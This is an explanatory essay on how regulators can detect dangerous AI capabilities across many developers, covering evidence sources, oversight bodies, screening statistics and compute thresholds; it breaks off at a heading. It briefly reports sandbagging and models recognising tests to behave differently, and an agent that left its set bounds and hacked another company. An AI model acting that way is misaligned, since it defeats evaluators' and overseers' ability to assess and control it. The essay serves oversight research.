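# Detecting dangerous AI capabilities across many developers without full access to their models

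## What a regulator can see from outside an AI company

Dozens of companies build general-purpose AI models, which handle many kinds of tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these models may be able to break into computer networks or guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a regulator responsible for the companies needs to find out which. No regulator has enough experts to send into every company with full access to every model, which would be the surest method. Regulators therefore have to rely on signs that take less work to gather: how much computing power went into a model, how the model scores on tests, what its developer reports, and what goes wrong once people use it.

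The European Union is one example of the staff shortage. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand access to the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates them. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, cites a researcher's estimate of about 35, out of some 145 in the whole AI Office, and puts the likely need at more than 150. Recruitment is slow, largely because AI companies pay more than the EU. In late August the Office wrote to more than 30 companies about a single issue, missing summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Someone also has to check whether any of those companies are building something dangerous, though most probably aren't.

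Developers also keep changing their models after release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment.

Regulators never learn of some models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies often use a model internally, or try it out on hired testers, well before wide release, and may never intend to release it. One of its examples is Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in December 2021 but, its documentation suggests, had built a year earlier. That year is a detection lag, the time between a capability or event arising and the regulator learning of it. The problem persists. In September 2026, the British government's testing institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States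 had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### Screening and audit

Screening is an inexpensive check that a regulator applies to many models to decide which to examine more closely. An audit is an in-depth examination of one developer or model, with access to internal information and staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, to interview employees, and to assess the company as a whole, because a model can do harm even if it is only used inside the company. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

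Companies already limit their own testing in a similar way. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the practice. A developer can begin by comparing a new model with an older one on standard tests. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology than a model the company has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, the developer tests for the specific skills that experts think a novice lacks and would need to make a weapon. The most expensive step is a simulation of the attack itself, in which novices work through a core sequence of steps with and without the model's help. The initial comparison is useful only if somebody has examined the older model properly, so a regulator that screens by comparison would also need a few thorough audits to provide a baseline.

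Systematic monitoring for dangerous AI capabilities took its current form in 2023. In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for such capabilities before and during training and again before release, and that governments track the results and require outside audits. In July, Anderljung and colleagues argued that because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and spread quickly, governments need registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers to see what developers are doing.

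### Which models, and which capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. Definitions vary across laws and among researchers. Brundage and colleagues include any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. Shevlane and colleagues also require a frontier model to differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. Anderljung and colleagues define it as a highly capable model that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the practices they propose apply before anyone knows whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They concede that the definition is too loose to write into law.

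Defining the frontier by distance from the best model has a different drawback, which is that a model can fall outside the definition without losing its dangerous capabilities. A model that can help someone make a pathogen today will still be able to do so when it is two years behind the leaders, and by then more companies will probably have one like it. A regulator that watches only the frontier would stop watching such models just as they become more common.

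A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping to make a biological weapon. Shevlane and colleagues meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They list nine such capabilities, which are hacking, weapons, deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning, building other AI systems, a model's ability to copy itself and pay for its own computers, and situational awareness. Situational awareness covers a model's ability to recognise whether it is in training, under test or in real use. It causes no harm directly, but it matters here because a model that can recognise a test can behave differently during one.

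### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what users can get from it

A high score on a hacking test is evidence of a model's capability. Whether the model would hack something without being asked depends on its propensity. Whether a stranger with an account could get it to hack something depends on its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop people from using a capability for harm.

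People often confuse what a model can do with what its safeguards allow it to do, usually because the model refuses to answer. If a model declines a question about a toxin, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it knows the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal, or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

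A chemistry test from October 2026 shows why measurements of capability and safeguards need to stay separate. Scale AI built the test with the US government's testing center, gave its 600 questions to roughly 30 frontier models, and kept the questions private so that no model could have seen them before. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally about 50% accurate on questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and the best reached about 67%. Those figures measure capability. Scale also found that models usually answered questions they had recognised as potentially harmful, which is a finding about safeguards. If the models had refused more often, a score that counted refusals as wrong answers would have understated their capability.

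Propensity is harder to test for, because the tester needs to know what a model does when it has a real opportunity and no instruction to take it. Sometimes the evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) left the bounds its developers had set and hacked another company, which increased the pressure on European regulators, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. No user had persuaded the agent to get around a filter, so a test of its refusals would have missed the danger, although a test of its hacking skill would have shown that it was capable of such an attack.

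For screening, capability is the most useful of these properties to know because it remains even if safeguards are suddenly lost. Anderljung and colleagues recount that when Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the model's parameters on several websites within a week. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and do this from the day of release. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts badly on its own. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and developers can fairly object that it gives them no credit for safeguards that work. It makes more sense as a way of choosing which developers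 to examine than as a verdict, since regulators can assess the safeguards during the examination.

### Five layers of evidence

A regulator outside the company has five kinds of evidence to work with.

- Compute and company records measure what went into a model: its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it (counted in FLOP, for floating-point operations), and the size of the company behind it.
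- Public scores measure how a model performs on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, in comparison with other models.
- Black-box access, the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs and nothing more, measures what outside testers can get the model to do on tasks of their own choosing.
- Developers' reports measure what a company has found out about its own models, so far as it is willing or obliged to disclose it.
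- Incidents measure what models have in fact done in the world, whether at a user's request or unprompted.

Compute is the signal a regulator could learn about earliest, even before training ends, but it is the least direct evidence of dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify frontier models, and also noted that better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model. Incidents are the most direct evidence that a model can do harm, but a regulator can observe them only after the harm or near miss has happened.

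The layers also differ in whether they cover models that a company hasn't released. Public scores and black-box tests mostly begin at release, unless the developer lets testers in sooner. For unreleased models, that leaves compute records, the developer's own reports, the occasional escape and whatever employees choose to pass on. The Commission has a confidential channel for employees, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Most of what a regulator knows about these models therefore comes from the company itself. British MPs heard in 2026 that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Two companies may therefore mean different things when they say a model is safe.

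Every layer also has a blind spot for abilities that nobody has thought to look for. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as a warning that a model can have abilities that nobody has yet discovered.

### The public bodies and their powers

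Four public bodies do much of this work, and only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to open up a model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives its mission as "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI". AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but it is not a regulator and has no legal right to see anything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal right of access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, along with weak controls on internal use and no compulsory incident reporting. Voluntary access can also depend on a third party. In September 2026, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models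 from AISI until an American review was complete. By October, however, a minister was saying that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also depends on companies' consent. A presidential order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access up to 30 days before a release. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was confidential and that neither side had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the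 US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. What it learns about a model is therefore of little use to regulators elsewhere.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access, impose fines, and bar a model from the European market.

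California's Office of Emergency Services receives information from AI developers but does not test their models itself. Under the state's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, developers report serious safety incidents to the office, and the largest developers also send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

### Misses and false alarms

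To catch a cancer early, a health service gives a cheap test to many people and performs a biopsy only on those with a suspicious result. Some people with the disease will pass the cheap test, and some healthy people will fail it and have an unnecessary biopsy.

A screen for AI models can miss a model that has the dangerous capability, or raise a false alarm by flagging a model that lacks it. The screen's sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that it flags, and its specificity is the share of models without the capability that it does not flag. Someone has to choose the score at which the screen flags a model, and for any given test, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

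If the screen misses a dangerous model, that model stays in use, or inside a company, with nobody examining it. If the screen flags a harmless model, experts have less time to examine the dangerous ones it also flagged, and Brussels has about three dozen such experts. How many flagged models turn out to be harmless depends on the quality of the test and on how many models on the market have the capability, a number that a regulator starting out does not know.

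## The statistics of screening many models

Screening many models depends on how well tests track the danger of each one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical framework for calculating how far a set of tests is likely to understate a single model's danger, and how long after the model crosses a danger threshold the tests are likely to reveal it. A regulator with dozens of developers also has to deal with false alarms and with misses that happen together, which the framework leaves out.

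### How far tests fall behind a single model

Bova and colleagues place danger on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. Each test checks for danger at one level. On a hacking scale, a level 3 test might involve exploiting a known software flaw, and a level 7 test might involve breaking into a well-defended network. The testers cannot see a model's true level, written y_t, which rises as developers improve their models. Tests above the true level never detect danger. Tests below it sometimes miss danger too, perhaps because the testers used poor prompts or wrote few tests for that level.

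The test sensitivity rate, r(y), measures the quality of the testing at each level y. It is roughly the number of successful detections that testers can expect per unit of the scale, as long as the model's true level is higher than y. It differs from a screen's sensitivity, which is a share of models and so cannot exceed 100%.

The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test succeeded. It is a lower bound on the true level. If a test succeeds at level 4 and the tests at levels 5 and 6 fail, the model is at least at level 4, but it may be higher because the tests at levels 5 and 6 may have been weak.

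For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, every test between that level and the true one has to fail. The more testing there is in the gap, the less likely this becomes. The probability is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from ŷ to y_t.

The integral adds up the rates across the gap, and exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The proof equates two expressions for the probability density of the highest success at level y. For the highest success to fall at y, a test must succeed there and every test above it must fail, so the density is r(y) × F(y). The density is also the slope of F, so r(y) equals the slope of F divided by F, which is the slope of F's logarithm. F is 1 at the true level y_t because the estimate cannot exceed it, so adding up r(y) from ŷ to y_t gives the formula.

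If the rate is the same at every level, k, the integral is k times the gap. The chance that the estimate falls at least one unit short is then exp(−k), which is 14% at a rate of 2 and 61% at a rate of 0.5. The average shortfall settles at 1/k, which is half a unit at the first rate and two units at the second. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but it is negative by their own definition (the average estimate minus the true level) because the estimate is too low on average.

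The same formula gives the detection lag. Suppose the danger threshold is at level 5 and the true level rises by one unit per time step. The lag is the time between the model crossing the threshold and a test first succeeding at a level between the threshold and the true level. Bova and colleagues compare two testing efforts, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. At the higher rate, the average lag is about 0.5 steps and a complete miss is very unlikely. At the lower rate, the average lag is about 1.5 steps, and there is a chance of about 0.08 (exp(−2.5)) that the testers still haven't noticed the crossing when the model reaches level 10.

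They then suppose that the testers lack the resources to write good tests for the most severe dangers, so the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker effort now has one unit of scale at a rate of 0.5 and four units at 0.1, so its chance of a miss is exp(−0.9), or about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for the stronger effort. The weaker effort's average lag falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average counts only the crossings that testers eventually notice, and many of the late detections have become misses. A regulator that judged its testing by how quickly it had caught past cases could therefore think it was getting better while it was missing more.

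If the threshold is above the drop, both efforts have more than an 80% chance of missing that a model has crossed it. With a threshold at level 8, for example, the chance is exp(−0.2), or 82%. Good testing below level 6 does not help reveal that a model has crossed level 8.

Concentrating tests on severe dangers delays the detection of lesser ones. Bova and colleagues swap the rates, so that testing is weak below level 6 and strong above it. Testers with the higher rate still find the crossing at level 5, but about one step later than before. Until then they have little warning, because with a rate of 0.1 the average estimate for a model at level 5 is only about 1. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests just above the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a testing effort that starts out well funded and then shrinks as companies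 race to release models. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the estimates fall far behind just past the threshold, and their earlier accuracy would give no warning of this.

This framework measures the lag in steps of AI progress, which a regulator has to convert into months. If models improve twice as fast and testers retest them continually, the lag in months halves, but the models are just as far past the threshold when somebody notices.

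### How well the assumptions hold

A single scale is easiest to defend when it covers only one capability. Most people would agree that breaking into a defended network is harder, and more dangerous, than exploiting a known flaw on an unprotected machine. But there is no obvious way to rank either against helping a novice grow a pathogen. A regulator could keep a separate scale for each capability. However, Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from combinations, such as long-term planning with deception, and they leave open how to link the scales.

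The assumption that tests never give false positives is harder to accept. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. When the estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds, one misleading success can make it too high. Suppose testers run 50 independent tests above a model's true level, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding anyway. There is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case the estimate is no longer a lower bound. False positives also give a company with a deadline an excuse to dismiss a real warning, which Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to effective testing.

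They also assume that new tests are independent of the old ones. But testers often write many questions from one template, and a model that fails one tends to fail the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for this. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

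The framework also leaves out sandbagging, which would lower the detection rate most for the models that testers most need to catch.

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows r(y) for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test frontier models, and found it too hard to infer the rates from them. Kaur suggests measuring something simpler with a positive control, a reference model that testers know has the capability. They run their procedure on it and count how often they find the capability. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report this rate, and without it nobody can tell how strongly a clean result suggests that a model lacks the capability.

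The testers need to know both how often the procedure detects the capability in models that have it (q₁) and how often it falsely reports the capability in models that lack it (q₀). A clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a clean result cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is instead 85%, it cuts them only to two-thirds, although the procedure is just as good at finding the capability where it exists. This calculation assumes that the tested model behaves like the reference model. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

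Clean results are especially weak evidence about rare behaviour. Kaur calculates that a model that produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of producing none in 520 attempts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 attempts. If the model produces a harmful output once in every 100 attempts, about 300 attempts are enough.

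### One screen, forty models

Suppose a regulator applies one screen to 40 models, 4 of which have the dangerous capability. The screen's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 85%. These numbers are invented, and the sensitivity is probably higher than a cheap test would achieve.

The regulator can expect the screen to flag 3.6 of the 4 capable models and 5.4 of the 36 others. Only 40% of those 9 flags are correct, even though the screen classifies most models correctly. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nine times as many models without the capability as with it. If misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of the four capable models is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

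The same screen performs very differently depending on how common the capability is.

| Models with the capability, out of 40 | Expected real flags | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are real | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 13% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 40% | 34% |
| 20 | 18 | 3 | 86% | 88% |

When a capability is new and only one company has it, most audits will find nothing, and people may complain that the screen is useless. Later, when half the models have it, nearly every audit will find something, but the screen will almost certainly have missed at least one model. An observer who knew only how many audits had found something would conclude that the screen had improved, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

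False alarms burden companies as well as the regulator. Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups unable to go through even a light audit might give up on launching a product.

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary audit. Kaur's rule for deciding whether to deploy a model also works for audits. If a miss is N times as bad as an unnecessary audit, the regulator should leave a model alone only if the odds that it is dangerous are lower than 1 to N. In the example, the screen leaves 31 models unflagged, and on average 0.4 of them have the capability, so the odds for any one of them are about 1 to 77. If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary audit, the regulator can leave these models alone. If it is 100 times as bad, the regulator should audit them all, and the screen has saved no work. For the harms at issue here, a ratio of 100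 looks low.

### When one blind spot hides several models

The 34% figure depends on the misses being independent, but they could all have the same cause. For example, the testers might not have given the models a tool that real hackers would provide and that every capable model needs. The screen would then either work on all four models or fail on all four.

Suppose a screen has a 10% chance of missing each of four dangerous models. If the misses are perfectly correlated rather than independent, the chance of missing all four rises from 0.01% (0.1⁴) to 10%. The average number of missed models stays at 0.4, and the chance of missing at least one falls from 34% to 10%. Failures are therefore less frequent, but each one misses all four models. This is worse if the screen is meant to find out whether a capability exists anywhere, because with independent misses the regulator will almost always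 catch at least one of the four and learn what to look for in the others.

Even if the shared cause explains only half of the misses, so that the screen fails on every capable model 5% of the time, the chance of missing all four is still about 5%.

Misses are likely to be shared across models, partly because a regulator would probably use the same tests and prompts on every model. Testers who did not know to ask GPT-3 to reason step by step would have underestimated it and any other model that needed the same prompt. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that this similarity grows as models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would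 produce.

Models from different companies can also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of this work measured whether tests overlook a dangerous capability in several models at once, and a wrong forecast is very different from a hidden hacking skill. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that a test's misses are independent across models.

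### What a second signal adds

A regulator with two signals can flag a model if either is positive, or only if both are. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes how these two rules work in medicine. The "either" rule catches more cases than the "both" rule but raises more false alarms. The size of the difference depends on whether the two signals are wrong on the same cases.

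The next table shows what the regulator in the example can expect if it adds a second, equally accurate signal. The table treats the four capable models as independent of each other, so only the relation between the signals changes.

| Rule for flagging a model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected flags (real ones) | Chance of missing at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 90% | 85% | 9.0 (3.6) | 34% |
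| Either signal, unrelated errors | 99% | 72% | 14.0 (4.0) | 4% |
| Either signal, errors correlated at 0.5 | 94.5% | 79% | 11.5 (3.8) | 20% |
| Either signal, identical errors | 90% | 85% | 9.0 (3.6) | 34% |
| Both signals, unrelated errors | 81% | 98% | 4.1 (3.2) | 57% |

If its errors are unrelated to the first signal's, a second signal cuts the chance of missing a capable model from 34% to 4%, but requires about five more audits. The benefit shrinks quickly as the errors become more correlated, and disappears if the two signals always make the same errors. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed. With a correlation of 0.5, the second signal catches 45% of the capable models the first missed, compared with 90% for an unrelated signal.

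A fairly poor signal that misses different models can therefore add more than a good signal that misses many of the same ones. An unrelated signal with a sensitivity of only 60% would raise the combined sensitivity to 96%, while a 90% signal whose errors are correlated at 0.5 would raise it to 94.5%. Two benchmarks of written biology questions are likely to miss similar models. A benchmark and a record of incidents have less in common, since a model that scores badly because of clumsy prompting can still turn up in a real attack.

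The same applies to misses that affect every capable model at once. If each of the two signals has a 10% chance of failing on all four models, the chance that both fail is 1% if the causes are unrelated and 10% if they have the same cause.

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the problem using a test that looks for traces of blood in stool as a sign of bowel cancer. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If its errors had been unrelated to the first test's, a repeat test would have been expected to raise the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Instead, the repeat missed the same patient and raised false alarms for 48 more of the 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers is a very small sample, so the repeat might do better elsewhere, but the false alarms are well established.

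According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers who combine medical tests commonly assume the tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another. An AI regulator would need to measure the dependence between its two signals by applying both to models that auditors have already examined thoroughly. With only a handful of such models, the estimate would be rough.

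The order of the tests also matters. A regulator that audits only the models its screen flags is using the "both" rule. The audit can clear a harmless model that the screen flagged, but it never examines a dangerous one that the screen missed, so the whole system can be no more sensitive than the screen, however good the audits are.

### Spreading tests over many developers

So far we have assumed that the regulator tests all 40 models once, at the right moment. In practice it will not reach some of them, and it will test others before they acquire the capability. Veterinary researchers face a similar problem with diseases that could appear on any farm. To account for this, Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, multiply three probabilities: that the affected farm is under surveillance, that someone examines it within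 the target time, and that the examination finds the disease.

Suppose a regulator can reach 80% of models, tests each one every six months, and wants to learn of a new capability within two months. If the test has a sensitivity of 90%, the chance of detecting the capability in time is 0.8 × 1/3 × 0.9, or 24%. A perfect test would raise this only to 27%, while using the original test twice as often would double it to 48%. This regulator would therefore do better with frequent, mediocre tests than with rare, excellent ones. That holds only if the misses do not share a cause, since repeating a test will not reveal a capability that it consistently misses.

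The chance of detecting at least one case rises as the capability spreads. If four developers' models acquire it, and the detections are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67%. Cameron and colleagues point out that this helps little, because by then the spread that early detection was supposed to prevent has already happened. They also define the time to detection as ending when somebody can act on the result, so it includes laboratory work and communication. For AI, it would include the delay before a company tells the regulator.

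A regulator can test some developers more often than others. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that simple surveillance calculations assume every animal is equally likely to be infected, which is usually false, and that testers can use the differences in risk by examining the highest-risk animals first. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* applies this idea to farms after an epidemic, looking for the selection that gives the best chance of finding any undiscovered infection on a fixed budget. A regulator could similarly test the AI models with the most training compute or the highest scores more often, but it would then take longer to find a capability that appeared in an unexpected place.

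Unlike livestock screened by a vet, a developer may respond to how a regulator chooses its targets. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) treats this as a game in which an auditor first commits to how it will divide its follow-up work and a developer then reacts. The paper gives a case where dividing the work in proportion to the harm at stake is not the best choice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies on a limited budget when the agents being audited may misreport. Extending its guarantees to a finite number of agents and to imperfect audits remains an open problem, and an AI regulator faces both conditions.

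A regulator could save effort by testing in stages, stopping early on models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tried this approach for checking whether a system treats demographic groups equally. For systems close to the legal limit, results often remained inconclusive after as many queries as an auditor could realistically make. A capability screen would probably have the same trouble with models near its threshold, so the regulator should decide in advance what to do with an inconclusive result.

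Each test has some chance of giving a wrong verdict, and an oversight system can tolerate only so many wrong verdicts. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) treats that limit as a budget to divide among the institutions that share the testing.

Continual monitoring would avoid the gaps between tests. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that predicts how a deployed AI system will interact with its surroundings, treats departures from the prediction as possible signs of a change in risk, and updates its estimate as it goes. Under stated assumptions, they derive results on detection time and the false alarm rate. However, their method follows one AI system at a time and needs a constant record of its interactions. Regulators generally don't have access to the developer's record, so they would still have to choose which models to test and when.

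## Records of training compute and company size

To test the riskiest models most often, a regulator needs to know which models are likely to be capable, ideally before anyone has tested them. Training compute is the earliest available sign of capability, so laws in Europe and the United States use it, sometimes together with the company's revenue, to decide which developers must report to the authorities.

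### How to count training compute

Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, a model predicts each token, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the prediction better. Predicting takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives the standard approximation:

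training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

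The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at top speed for a week executes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten weeks. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a more realistic 40% of top speed, the same run would need about 13,000 chips.

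The EU accepts either method if the estimate is within 30% of the true figure, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A model reported at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have taken almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. This margin matters only for models close to the threshold, and Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical when the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold each year.

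The choice of which operations to count matters more. A developer first pre-trains a model on a huge body of text, then improves it in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The EU and California count both stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance measured only pre-training compute, and because developers would otherwise have to recount for every new variant. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. Since then, developers have begun using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Leaving out post-training would therefore miss much more compute now.

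Under EU rules, someone who retrains another developer's model takes on a developer's obligations only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone could therefore retrain it, perhaps on hacking or biology, using more compute than the systemic-risk threshold without taking on those obligations.

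### Who can check the figure

Developers know their own compute best, but they have a reason to underreport it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, warns against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. When an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide this, many did nothing to comply.

Companies that rent out chips can independently check a developer's reported training compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can measure how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data, which developers guard closely. This does not work for developers such as Google or Meta that train models on their own chips.

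Anyone else has to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 33 publicly known models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The list ends in mid-2025. Where a developer has disclosed enough about its model or hardware, Epoch calculates the compute directly. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on those models, withholding their true figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵.

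Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outside estimates are therefore weakest for several of the developers that a regulator most needs to watch. Estimates derived from benchmark scores add no information beyond the scores, so a regulator can't use them as a second signal.

The gap has widened since that list ended. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although xAI had released the model in July 2025. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so a regulator has to get the figures from the developers or infer them from records of chip use.

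### Thresholds in law

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's *AI Act* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission and take on further duties, but it can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the European market significantly.

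President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model estimated to exceed the biological threshold, but none officially reported to exceed the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

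States have since passed their own laws. California's 2025 act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have additional duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue test.

| Rule | Test | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
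| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ FLOP, and able to generate language, images or video | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| California, 2025 act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties for the developer |
| California, 2025 act | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Additional duties |
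| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Duties from January 2027 |
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Duty to notify the government, until January 2025 |

### Compute as a first filter

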